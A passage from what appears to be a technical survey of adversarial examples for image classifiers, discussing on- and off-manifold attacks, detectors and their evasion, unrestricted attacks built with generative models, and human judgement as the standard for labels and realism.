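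Some adversarial examples stay on the data manifold, but Stutz and colleagues found these much harder to obtain than ordinary ones. One on-manifold attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, whereas ordinary PGD added what looked like random noise. As they increased the training set from 250 images to 40,000, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed unless they used adversarial training.

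They concluded that on-manifold errors are generalisation errors, the ordinary mistakes a classifier makes on new samples of P. The different response to extra data is better evidence for the fourth claim than the right angles. It is also consistent with a 2026 test by Salvatore and colleagues, in which a standard CIFAR-10 network was accurate on clean images but had no robust accuracy.

### The dimpled manifold model

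In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed a reason why gradients should point away from the surface. In a simplified picture, all natural images lie on a flat sheet halfway up a box, with clusters of cats and of guacamole alternating like the squares of a chessboard. A classifier could separate them with vertical walls between the clusters, or with a single, nearly horizontal boundary that follows the sheet, passing slightly below the cats and slightly above the guacamole. The two are equally accurate on the sheet, where all the training and test images are.

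Shamir and colleagues argue that training finds the second kind of boundary because it is easier to build. In their account, the boundary first moves close to the whole sheet and then forms shallow dimples around the training images. The dimples can stay shallow if the classifier's score changes steeply in the vertical direction. But near an image, the distance to the boundary is roughly

(score margin) / (steepness of the score),

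so a steep score also means that a very short vertical move changes the answer. The perturbation doesn't look like guacamole because it hardly moves the cat towards the real guacamole images. It only moves the cat below the sheet, where the classifier labels everything "guacamole".

Shamir and colleagues plotted the boundary in low-dimensional examples and saw it behave this way. For a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell in the first few rounds of training and then stopped falling. They acknowledge that this distance was already small before training, so the measurement is only weak evidence for the first phase.

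Shamir and colleagues also divided PGD perturbations into parts along and away from a surface that they had approximated with an autoencoder. In the examples they show, the part away from the surface was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the surface barely affected the scores, although it was the part that made visual sense. When the target was "ship", for instance, it turned the grass around a plane blue. But this part was also much shorter, so its small effect does not show that the classifier is insensitive to such changes. In a fairer test, they forced the entire attack to stay on the surface, and it then needed a much larger perturbation. An attack confined to directions away from the surface needed a perturbation only slightly larger than an unrestricted attack did.

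The model also offers an explanation for a puzzling experiment that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published in 2019. They attacked every training image, relabelled it with the wrong class the attack had produced, and trained a new network on these images alone. The new network never saw a cat-like image labelled "cat", but it still labelled many unmodified cats correctly. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that the perturbations contained real but imperceptible features of the target class. In the dimpled picture, the first network's boundary lies a distance h below the cats, and the attack moves them to 2h below the sheet, where that network labels them guacamole. The second network must put its boundary above these images, perhaps back at h below the sheet. An unmodified cat is above that boundary, so the second network labels it a cat.

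Shamir and colleagues describe the two explanations as complementary, and this experiment can't distinguish between them. The dimpled model also doesn't explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another, which they list as the main open problem.

If the model is right, the direction of an attack also depends on the network. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so an attack has to move further off the surface to change the label, and the gradient points partly along the surface. This agrees with Addepalli and colleagues' attack on an adversarially trained network, which gave images of frogs some features of a deer. Finding that attacks on a standard network leave the surface at right angles therefore doesn't establish that attacks on a robust network do.

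### Errors on the surface of a sphere

Adversarial examples can also exist when perturbed points must stay on the surface. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used the same 500-dimensional task as Jacobsen and colleagues, with spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points and found no errors when they tested it on another 20 million.

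They then ran PGD, rescaling the point after each step to keep it on its original sphere. Every point the attack visited was as likely under P as the starting point and had the same true label. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A theorem in the same paper explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong. For a given μ, the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a cap around one pole. In n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator. A cap of share μ begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1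 − μ)/√n above the equator, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative normal distribution, and the average distance to the nearest error can't be much larger than this height.

For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. At an error rate of one in 10 million, it is only about 0.23. These limits apply to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training, so the only way to push the errors much farther away is to make them much rarer.

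This result disproves the general claim that adversarial examples must lie off the data surface. It is less informative about photographs, because the sphere's surface has 499 of the space's 500 dimensions, so only one direction leads away from it. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance to the nearest error of about 0.52, or half the radius. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors.

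They also checked whether a similar limit could explain errors on MNIST. An artificial set of errors covering 1% of the digits could be 6.59 away from the digits on average, while the errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were 1.3 away on average. The network's errors were therefore much closer than its error rate required.

### Rendered objects with a known distribution

Madan and colleagues rendered half a million images that are more realistic and whose distribution is also known exactly. The images show 3D models in 11 categories. Ten numbers described the camera, including its position, the point it faced and its field of view, and eleven more described each of one to four lights. The researchers drew all these numbers from fixed ranges.

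From a correctly classified picture, their search samples slightly different camera settings, renders them, keeps those on which the network does worst, and samples again around those. It stops at the first error or after 15 rounds. The object never changes, so the true label stays the same. They also ran a version that varied the lights instead. Madan and colleagues report the following results, with the average change given as a share of the available range:

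| Network | Accuracy on ordinary renders | Camera search found an error | Average camera change | Light search found an error | Average light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
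| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

Almost without exception, the camera search succeeded more often against less accurate networks. This pattern is expected if the errors are ordinary generalisation errors. ResNet18 misclassified a quarter of random renders, and Madan and colleagues found these mistakes spread throughout the range of camera settings. If nearby views were wrong independently with a probability of 25%, five of them would include at least one error 76% of the time. Errors in nearby views are not independent, but they are common enough that a directed search should often find one. Each success rate also comes from samples of only 20 starting images, repeated ten times, so small differences between networks mean little.

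These errors lie inside P, but they do not show that norm-bounded attacks stay inside P, because the search bounded changes to the camera rather than to the pixels.

Madan and colleagues favour an explanation in which high-dimensional data lie close to the true boundaries between classes, so that small mistakes in the learned boundary affect many inputs. Their evidence comes from synthetic points with uniformly distributed coordinates, where the errors formed a band next to the true boundary. In 100 dimensions, the search for errors was just as successful after 20,000 of these errors were added to 100,000 training points. In 500 dimensions, it still succeeded with 10 million training points. They could not repeat the boundary test on rendered objects, because it is hard to define where, for example, a car stops being a car.

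### Curves with computable labels

Kindermans and Staats designed their Squiggles datasets for this test. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. A program computes the true label from the 100 points that define the curve, so the researchers can relabel any curve after changing it. Each image has 3,600 pixels but depends only on those 100 points in the plane, so the surface has at most 200 dimensions.

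They trained a standard network on 66 million images without repeating any. They then attacked it either through the numbers that generate the curve, which keeps the image on the surface, or through the pixels:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| On the surface, at the most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| On the pixels, L2 bound of 0.15 | 12.86% |
| On the pixels, L2 bound of 0.15, after training with noise | 92.84% |

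Spread evenly over the image, the pixel perturbation would change each pixel by 0.15/60 = 0.0025, which is less than one brightness step. The sizes of the two attacks can't be compared directly because they have different units, but Kindermans and Staats reported the on-surface attack at the most damaging size they tried. Larger sizes did less damage because they often turned the curve into one that was easier to classify.

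They also estimated how far each curve was from the true boundary, meaning how much it had to change before it gained or lost a crossing. About 6% of ordinary test curves were within the smallest distance they tried, compared with 53% of those the network misclassified. Errors from the on-surface attack were also closer to the boundary than typical curves, so they were mostly hard cases. The pixel attack caused errors on easy cases, which were no closer to the boundary than typical curves and often involved an obvious crossing.

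Kindermans and Staats tested whether leaving the surface caused the errors by training a second network on curves with Gaussian noise added to the pixels. They reasoned that the noise thickens the surface until it includes the perturbed images. Errors under the pixel attack fell from 87% to 7%, and most of the remaining errors were hard cases.

This supports the fourth claim well, but the noise may also have made the network smoother in general. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel has an L2 length close to 0.08 × 60 = 4.8, so training almost never produced an image within 0.15 of a clean one, even though the density is high there. The network still had to generalise from longer perturbations to shorter ones.

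Noise training also becomes harder to apply as images grow. At 120 × 120 pixels, the L2 bound must double to 0.30 to keep the same perturbation per pixel, and the noise-trained network's accuracy under that attack was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats note that similar noise training had helped much less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Approximate on-manifold attacks on photographs

For photographs, researchers have to approximate the surface. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, ran PGD on the input code of a generative model that produces images of a chosen class. They compared this with ordinary PGD on the pixels:

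| Dataset | Training | Accuracy under pixel PGD | Accuracy under generator PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Adversarial training on pixels gave little protection against the generator attack, and training against the generator attack left the CIFAR-10 network with only 3.21% accuracy under pixel PGD. The two attacks evidently exploit different weaknesses, as Stutz and colleagues had argued. But Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold examples matter much more for robustness than the off-manifold hypothesis suggests.

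The results don't show that small moves along the true surface are so damaging, because the generated images can be far from the originals in pixels and their plausibility depends on the quality of the generator. The generator's class guarantees an image's label only if the generator never produces a poor example. On Squiggles, where the surface and the labels were exact, the on-surface attack was weak. However, that network was trained on 66 million images, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so on-surface errors could be much more common on CIFAR-10.

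Xiao and colleagues also ran an attack with an L2 bound on the pixels, restricted either to the 500 directions in which training images of a class vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network fell to 12% with the most variable directions and 22% with the least variable, compared with about 5% for unrestricted PGD. They count the first attack as on-manifold, but a flat space of 500 dimensions contains many images that are far from a curved surface of about 20 dimensions. Both restricted attacks fooled the network on most images, so success in this experiment did not depend on using either set of directions.

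### Why researchers classify the same images differently

The disagreement described earlier, over whether a perturbed photograph is OOD, comes from different definitions of the term. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* considers only perturbations that preserve an image's meaning, and stipulates that x and x + δ are then either both in-distribution or both OOD. If a cat photograph is in-distribution, its perturbed version is too by definition, so no experiment on the pixels could contradict this. Madan and colleagues ask whether the process that generated the training data could have produced the image. Their renderer adds no pixel noise, so a render with added noise is OOD by their test.

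Bringing in sensor noise makes the answer depend on ε. Take the earlier example of a camera whose Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 2 brightness steps. If a perturbation changes all 3,072 values by k steps, its density under this noise is lower than that of typical noise by a factor of

exp(−3,072 × (k²/4 − 1)/2),

assuming that no other noiseless photograph lies closer. For k = 8 the factor is about 10^−10,000. For k = 1 the exponent is positive, so the perturbed image is actually *more* probable than one with typical noise. Four definitions then give these verdicts:

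| Definition of in-distribution | Perturbation of 1/255 | Perturbation of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Same status as the seed while the meaning stays the same | In | In |
| On the exact noiseless surface | Out | Out |
| At least as probable as a photograph with typical sensor noise | In | Out |
| Inside the support of P, with Gaussian noise | In | In |

The criterion in the second row also excludes practically every real photograph, and the one in the fourth includes static. The third is closest to the meaning of "plausible sample" used here. It supports the detection paper's conclusion at the bound of 1/255 used in that paper's experiments, and the conclusion of Madan and colleagues at the usual bound. It is still crude, because it depends only on the length of the perturbation and not on its pattern.

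The detection experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. Each detector used a threshold that rejects 5% of clean photographs. On CIFAR-10, the nine detectors flagged between 4.0% and 13.0% of the attacked images, and eight of them flagged more than 5%. So most attacked images passed, but as a group they looked slightly more unusual than clean ones. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on confidence flagged only 0.06%, so by its measure the attacked images were less suspicious than clean photographs. This would happen if the attack made the classifier confident in its wrong answers.

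The same paper gives another reason not to define membership by a detector's output. When the attacker targeted the detector instead of the classifier, a change of one brightness step was enough to raise the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted by the best standard detector for CIFAR-10 from 4.17% to 99.02%. Under any reasonable definition of P, a one-step change does not turn an image of a mailbox into a sample of CIFAR-10.

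### What detection can settle

Early detectors of adversarial examples applied statistical tests to the input or to the network's internal activity. Some compared batches of inputs using measures such as the maximum mean discrepancy, which estimates from samples how much two distributions differ. If such a test reliably separates attacked batches from clean ones, the attack has changed the distribution, but any particular image in the batch may still be plausible.

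These tests worked on attackers who ignored them. An attacker who knows the test can include it in the attack and maximise

J(x + δ, y) − λ · s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where s is the detector's suspicion score and λ sets how much weight it gets. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Their success means that the ball around a photograph contains errors that those tests accept. These errors may still be implausible under P, since the tests may simply be poor at measuring plausibility.

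Florian Tramèr explained in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) why good detection should be difficult to achieve. Suppose that a classifier can reject inputs, and that it is robust at distance ε in the following sense. It labels the clean image x correctly without rejecting it, and for every input within ε of x it either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr used it to construct a second classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

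1. Given an input z, the second classifier searches all points within ε/2 of z for one that the first classifier accepts, and returns the label of that point.
2. If z is an attacked version of x at a distance of at most ε/2, then x itself is among the points searched. The first classifier accepts x, so the search always finds something.
3. Any point found is within ε/2 of z, and z is within ε/2 of x. The point is therefore within ε of x, where the first classifier gives only correct labels to the inputs it accepts.

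The argument works separately for each clean image, so the second classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the first one's success rate at ε. Tramèr calls the second classifier inefficient because its search would take far too long for real images. But the reduction is useful for checking published claims, because a report of near-perfect detection at 8/255 implies that a near-perfect classifier at 4/255 exists and can be obtained from the same training data. Tramèr found that most of the published detectors he examined implied far more robustness than researchers had achieved by other means. This is a reason to doubt the detection results, but it doesn't prove them wrong, since an inefficient classifier may be possible where an efficient one is not.

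The reduction also shows what a designer could gain if the off-manifold hypothesis were true. If every norm-bounded error within ε of a photograph lay outside S(P), a designer with a perfect test for membership in S(P) could get robust detection at ε by rejecting everything outside S(P), and a robust classifier at ε/2 by searching for the nearest plausible image. Some defences attempt something similar by using a generative model to move each input back to the surface before classifying it. Attackers defeated prominent defences of this kind, which Kindermans and Staats attribute to the difficulty of learning an accurate surface, not to the idea itself. Even a perfect membership test would miss errors inside P, like those that Madan and colleagues found, whenever they fall within ε of a photograph.

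## Attacks without a norm bound and the human judges they rely on

A norm bound lets researchers assume that an attacked photograph keeps its true label and still looks natural. Neither assumption is safe when the attacker can submit images far from any collected photograph. Researchers who study such attacks usually use a generative model to produce images that are likely to have the right label and look natural, then ask people whether the images do.

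### Searching the codes of an image generator

Song and colleagues attacked classifiers with a conditional generator g(z, y), a network that turns a list of random numbers z, called a code, and a class y into an image of that class. They trained it alongside an auxiliary classifier that checks the class of each image. The attacker chooses the class y that people should see and the wrong label t that the attacked classifier should give, then searches for a code that minimises

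−log p(t | g(z, y)) + (λ₁/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y | g(z, y)).

Here p is the confidence of the attacked classifier, c is the confidence of the auxiliary classifier, z⁰ is a random starting code and m is the number of values in it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the terms they multiply.

The first term is small when the attacked classifier is confident in t, and the last is small when the auxiliary classifier still recognises class y. The middle term limits how far the search may move from z⁰, but it measures distance in the code, where a small change can reshape a whole digit. Song and colleagues included it for variety, because without it the search might end at the same image every time. If the generator only returns stored test images, and the attacker may add a little noise to the pixels, the search resembles PGD.

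The auxiliary classifier can be wrong about the label, so Song and colleagues had five paid online workers label each image and took the majority vote. Workers could choose "N/A" for an image that belonged to no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, 99.6% of the votes matched the dataset's labels. Song and colleagues used digits and faces, and avoided CIFAR-10 because workers find its classes harder to tell apart.

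They attacked two MNIST networks with certified defences, generating 1,000 images per digit for each. The networks misclassified all of these images by design, and the workers confirmed the intended digit for 86.6% of the images made for one network and 88.8% of those made for the other. The second network had a certificate that no norm-bounded attack at ε = 0.1 could succeed on more than 5.8% of digits. The attack doesn't contradict this certificate, because it wasn't norm-bounded. The 5.8% and 88.8% aren't comparable, because the first is the share of given digits that an attacker might turn into errors and the second is the share of misclassified images whose intended digit the workers confirmed.

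The workers rejected many images intended as a 1, accepting only 57.3% of those made for the second network. A generator that seldom produces a bad image can still yield many bad attacks, because the search selects for them. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the images intended as a 7 looks like a 1, and that the classifier correctly labels these "1" but also mislabels one in 10,000 of the clear 7s as a 1. An attacker who keeps every intended 7 labeled "1" will collect about ten bad images for each valid attack. Somebody therefore has to check the attacks themselves, in addition to measuring the generator's quality on ordinary samples.

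To test realism, Song and colleagues paired each attacked image with a real digit and asked workers which one was synthetic. Workers who could not tell the difference would be right half the time. For comparison, they ran PGD with bounds large enough (0.31 and 0.2) to reach similar success rates.

| Attacked network | Workers spotted the PGD image | Workers spotted the generated image |
|---|---|---|
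| First certified network | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Second certified network | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits were more realistic than heavily perturbed ones, but workers could still usually pick them out. A majority vote would not have revealed this, because a digit can be easy to read but still obviously artificial.

### A contest with unanimous judges

In the same year, Brown and colleagues proposed their contest, in which models classify pictures as birds or bicycles. An attacker could submit any image, made by any method. To break a defence, the attacker needed one image that every judge considered unambiguous and that the model confidently misclassified.

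At least three judges would see each image, and all of them had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other. Both answers were worded to mean that the judge was also confident no other judge would disagree. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half of the image, with no part cut off or hidden. Paintings, toys and sculptures did not count, but photorealistic renderings did.

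These rules replace the norm bound as the way to preserve an image's label, but they hardly restrict how natural the image looks. A complete, unmistakable bird covered in coloured static would seem to qualify. The contest therefore tested for unrestricted adversarial examples, as defined earlier, whether or not they were realistic.

The option to abstain made the defender's task more feasible, since a model could reject anything that looked unlike its training data. To rule out models that always abstain, the organisers allowed abstention on at most 20% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

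Requiring unanimity helps protect the defender from doubtful images, but repeated attempts weaken that protection. Suppose that each judge independently has a 60% chance of calling a borderline image a definite bird. A majority of five judges would accept the image 68% of the time, and a unanimous panel of three only 22% of the time. But the rules let each team submit ten attacks a day, and a single success was enough. If a team submits ten borderline images that all fool the model, the chance that the panel accepts at least one is 1 − 0.784¹⁰ ≈ 91%. An attacker can therefore exploit the judges' errors as well as the model's. The proposal partly addressed this by letting defenders appeal to a review board.

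### Attacks that use diffusion models

Recent attacks mostly use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove a little of it at each step until an image appears. The attacker can influence every step. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, do this without a seed. At each step, their method estimates the finished image x̂ and nudges the process in the direction that raises

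J(x̂, y) + λ · h(x̂) · e(y),

where J is the classifier's loss on the intended class y, h(x̂) is a list of numbers that CLIP computes from the image, and e(y) is the corresponding list for the name of the class. The second term rewards images that CLIP matches to the name. The diffusion model also receives the class name and a description based on real images of the class.

The two terms conflict. On one dataset, Yu and colleagues raised a ResNet-50's error rate from 40.2% to 73.8% by making the nudges five times as strong. But above twice the usual strength, they found many more images that no longer showed the intended class. An aeroplane, for example, began to look strange. The error rate counts every disagreement with the intended class, so it also rises when an image no longer shows an aeroplane and the classifier correctly rejects that label. Increasing λ to a thousand times its usual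 value reduced the error rate to 15.9%.

Yu and colleagues inspected images themselves and also tested the labels indirectly by adding the images to the training data under their intended classes. Badly wrong labels should make the retrained network worse, but a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 78.4% to 79.7%. Images from the same diffusion model with no attack raised it to 79.4%, so the gain is weak evidence about the labels of the attacked images.

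Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, start from a photograph and search over written instructions for an image editor. If G(x, w) is the photograph x after the editor has followed instruction w, and F_k is the classifier's confidence in class k, the attack maximises

max over k ≠ y of F_k(G(x, w)) − F_y(G(x, w)).

A positive score means that the classifier ranks a wrong class above the correct one. A language model that can read images proposes instructions for changing the background, the weather, or the materials and colours, and the attack combines those that raise the score. The attack may query the classifier at most 100 times per photograph. The same language model then checks that the main object is intact and that the edit is plausible.

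The attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight ImageNet classifiers, with an average of 6 to 14 queries per success. It succeeded most often against the two adversarially trained networks, although both used an early version of that training. These percentages depend on the language model's judgement of which edits preserve the label. Song, Go and Jung also report automatic measures of image quality, but a high score doesn't confirm that the object still belongs to its original class.

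### Attacks as samples from a product of distributions

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, describe attacks on a given seed with a formula that has separate factors for similarity and misclassification. For a seed x, an attacked image x′ and a target label t, they sample x′ from

p(x′ | x, t) ∝ q(x′ | x) · exp(−c · J(x′, t)),

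where ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor". The distance distribution q is high for images similar to the seed. The exponential, which they call the victim distribution, is high where the loss for label t is low, so it favours images that the classifier labels t. The number c sets how strongly it does so.

Many attacks minimise a weighted sum c₁D(x, x′) + cJ(x′, t), where D is a distance. If q is proportional to exp(−c₁D), multiplying it by exp(−cJ) gives exp(−(c₁D + cJ)), so images with the lowest weighted sum are the most probable. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker who follows the gradient of this sum, adding suitable random noise at each step, produces samples from the product. When D is the squared L2 distance, q is a Gaussian centred on the seed. An attacker who uses this penalty treats images as similar if they differ by a plausible amount of Gaussian noise.

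A uniform distribution gives the norm-bounded attack. Let V be the volume of the ε-ball around the seed, and set

q(x′ | x) = 1/V if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.

The product is then zero outside the ball, so every sample obeys the bound. Inside the ball, q is constant and only the loss matters. For any two points a and b in the ball, the ratio of their densities is

p(a) / p(b) = exp(c · (J(b, t) − J(a, t))).

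At c = 0, all points in the ball are equally likely and the attack is just random noise. If a has a loss of 0.1 and b has a loss of 2.1, then a is about 7 times as likely as b at c = 1, and about 500 million times as likely at c = 10. As c grows without limit, the samples concentrate on the points with the lowest loss in the ball, which solve

minimise J(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This is the norm-bounded attack with a chosen target. For an untargeted attack, where any error counts, the exponential becomes exp(c · J(x′, y)), and the same argument gives the maximisation at the start of this report.

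The attack becomes unrestricted when q comes from a generative model instead. Zhang and colleagues train one on many copies of the seed, transformed in ways they believe preserve its meaning, such as rotation, scaling and smooth distortion. Alternatively, they fine-tune a pretrained diffusion model on the seed alone. A model fine-tuned on a photograph of a hamster can give high density to images of the hamster that differ greatly in their pixels. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that the choice of q implicitly defines a distance. Up to a constant, this distance is −log q(x′ | x), so a rotated digit may be closer to the original than the same digit with a faint checkerboard over it.

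This formula still assumes that the label stays the same, but that assumption now depends on the choice of q. Zhang and colleagues call their choice of transformations subjective, and a poor choice can produce images for which the target label is correct. For instance, rotating a 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9. If q allows that rotation and the target label is "9", the victim distribution will give more probability to images that really show a 9. With a Gaussian q, they found that attacked digits showed traces of both the original and the target class. They attribute the resemblance to the target to what the classifier has learned about digits, which is more pronounced after adversarial training.

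### A definition based on human ratings

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, propose a definition of unrestricted adversarial examples that includes human responses, along with a procedure for measuring them. It is narrower than the definition by Song and colleagues, which requires only a true label and a wrong prediction. Fazlija and colleagues start from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that no norm bound on the pixels describes, and obtains x′. The result is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

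1. *Semantic preservation.* The label that people most often give to x′ is the one they most often give to x.
2. *Attack success.* The classifier's label for x′ differs from the one people most often give to x′.
3. *Δ-imperceptibility.* |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average, and Δ is a chosen tolerance.

Without the assumption about x, an attacker could succeed trivially by submitting an unchanged image that the classifier already got wrong, or by using an image with two correct labels and counting the classifier's answer as an error when it gives the second.

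The third condition compares attacked images with the distribution the originals come from, not with an ideal of photographic realism. ImageNet contains old, badly lit, low-resolution photographs, so an attacked image with these flaws can still satisfy it. The same definition can apply to drawings or computer-generated scenes.

The first and third conditions require an original image for comparison. Fazlija and colleagues therefore exclude attacks that create images without a seed, including the generator attack that introduced the term in 2018. The attack by Yu and colleagues falls outside the definition for the same reason. Researchers can still ask people to label the images these attacks produce, and compare ratings of the whole set with ratings of real images.

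To test the third condition, Fazlija and colleagues collected ratings from 346 people. Each participant first had to pass a colour-vision test and show that they could recognise modified images. They then rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 attacked ones, in random order, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six additional items served as attention checks. Every attack targeted the same adversarially trained ResNet-50.

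A study that finds no significant difference between real and attacked images may simply have had too few participants. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes that the ratings differ by more than Δ until the data show otherwise. They set Δ at 0.2 points, based on how much the ratings of real images varied between their first three experiments. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models:

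| Attack | Success against the network | Mean rating, attacked | Mean rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (colour) | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv (colour) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool (colour) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| Zhang and colleagues (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
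| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack came close to passing. Zhang and colleagues had described their changes as difficult for people to detect. Their attack had the smallest gap, but that gap was still more than five times the tolerance, and the attack fooled the network least often. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network forces attackers to make more visible changes, so the same attacks might look better against a standard network.

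The participants rated how modified an image looked, not which object it showed, so their ratings do not test the first condition. This matters for ACA because Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. The test also compares average ratings, which can hide obvious fakes. If people rated 72.5% of an attack's images +2 and the other 27.5% −2, the mean would be 0.9, about the same as for real photographs.

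### Objections to human judgement as the standard

Cost is the most practical objection. Fazlija and colleagues estimate that one study of one attack costs about £215. They also tried GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which would cost at most about $5 for the same attack. It gave 95.8% of real photographs a positive rating and correctly gave negative ratings to about 90% of images from most attacks. For Zhang and colleagues' attack, which gave the human raters the most difficulty, the latter figure fell to 29.5%. Newer models may do better, but researchers would have to compare them with people again.

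The cost also rules out using a panel the way attackers use a classifier. At £215 for 50 participants each rating 100 images, a rating costs about 4.3p. PGD needs a gradient at every step, and people don't supply gradients. An attacker could estimate one by changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in turn and asking for a new rating, but a hundred steps would take about 307,000 ratings and cost roughly £13,000 for a single image. The result would still be useless, because ordinary variation between raters would hide the effect of changing one value.

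Nobody can therefore train a network, or run a gradient attack, directly against human judgement. This also affects how defences are evaluated, since robust accuracy is supposed to measure performance under the *worst* allowed input, and a panel can judge only the inputs that a particular attack found. The problem is less serious for attacks that try a small number of large changes. At 100 edited images per photograph and five ratings each, a search like that of Song, Go and Jung would cost about £22 in ratings.

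People's answers also depend on what they are asked. A clear painting of a bird would get the label "bird" in a majority vote, but Brown and colleagues would reject it because it is a depiction. Participants in the SCOOTER study might rate it "definitely real" if they saw no signs of editing. These participants also knew they were looking for modifications and had just practised finding them. A security guard glancing at a monitor might miss changes that they noticed, so failing an imperceptibility test doesn't show that an attack would fail in use.

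Realism ratings also depend on the other images in the study. Real photographs averaged between 0.92 and 1.03 in four of the experiments, but only 0.72 alongside ACA's images and 0.59 alongside those of Zhang and colleagues. All six experiments drew their real photographs from the same collection. Fazlija and colleagues think that the less obvious attacks made participants suspicious of every image. Such suspicion would lower a photograph's rating without changing its probability under P. Even the highest average for real photographs was only about halfway from zero to the top of the scale.

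People are also susceptible to some adversarial perturbations. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported norm-bounded examples that fooled both image classifiers and people who had only a limited time to look. Bartoldson and colleagues' more recent estimate of human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images also suggests that attacks within the usual norm bound can fool people. If the true label is whatever a person answers, the true label of a perturbed cat image could be "dog" after a brief glance and "cat" after a longer look. A study that relies on human labels therefore has to fix the viewing conditions, which can determine whether an image counts as an attack.

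### Why people remain the standard for labels

Defenders of human judgement can accept these points and still argue that nothing else could settle the label in many tasks. A handwritten mark is a 7 because readers take it for one. If competent readers with enough time disagree about a mark, no hidden fact makes one of them right. The mark is ambiguous, and their disagreement gives information about the category. Defenders can answer the time-limited experiments by saying that the true label is the one people settle on under good conditions, so mistakes made in a hurry don't change it. The unanimity rule of Brown and colleagues fits this view because it uses only images whose label nobody doubts.

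This argument applies only to categories that human recognition defines. A program can determine whether one of Kindermans and Staats's curves crosses itself, whatever people see, and a biopsy can prove a radiologist wrong about whether an X-ray shows a tumour.

The argument also doesn't extend to realism, even for cats and handwritten digits. Whether a camera could have produced an image depends on cameras and the world, and people can misjudge it. They may doubt a genuine photograph of an overturned bus and accept a generated image of a street. A panel measures whether people notice something odd. This is the right measure when the attacker has to get past a human observer, but it can't establish how probable an input is under P or W.

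## Probability, typicality and statistical distance as measures of realism

An input's probability under P is defined mathematically, so it should be possible to assess it without human judges. In *What makes an image realistic?*, Theis (2024) counts an image as realistic if it is a plausible sample from a stated distribution. A handwritten digit is then realistic for a distribution of digits but not for one of natural photographs. Theis looks for a critic, a function U(x) that is low for realistic inputs and high for unrealistic ones.

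### Probability

The simplest critic scores an input by its improbability:

U(x) = −log P(x).

It works when unrealistic inputs are also improbable. Under a distribution of photographs, static has a minuscule probability and therefore a high score.

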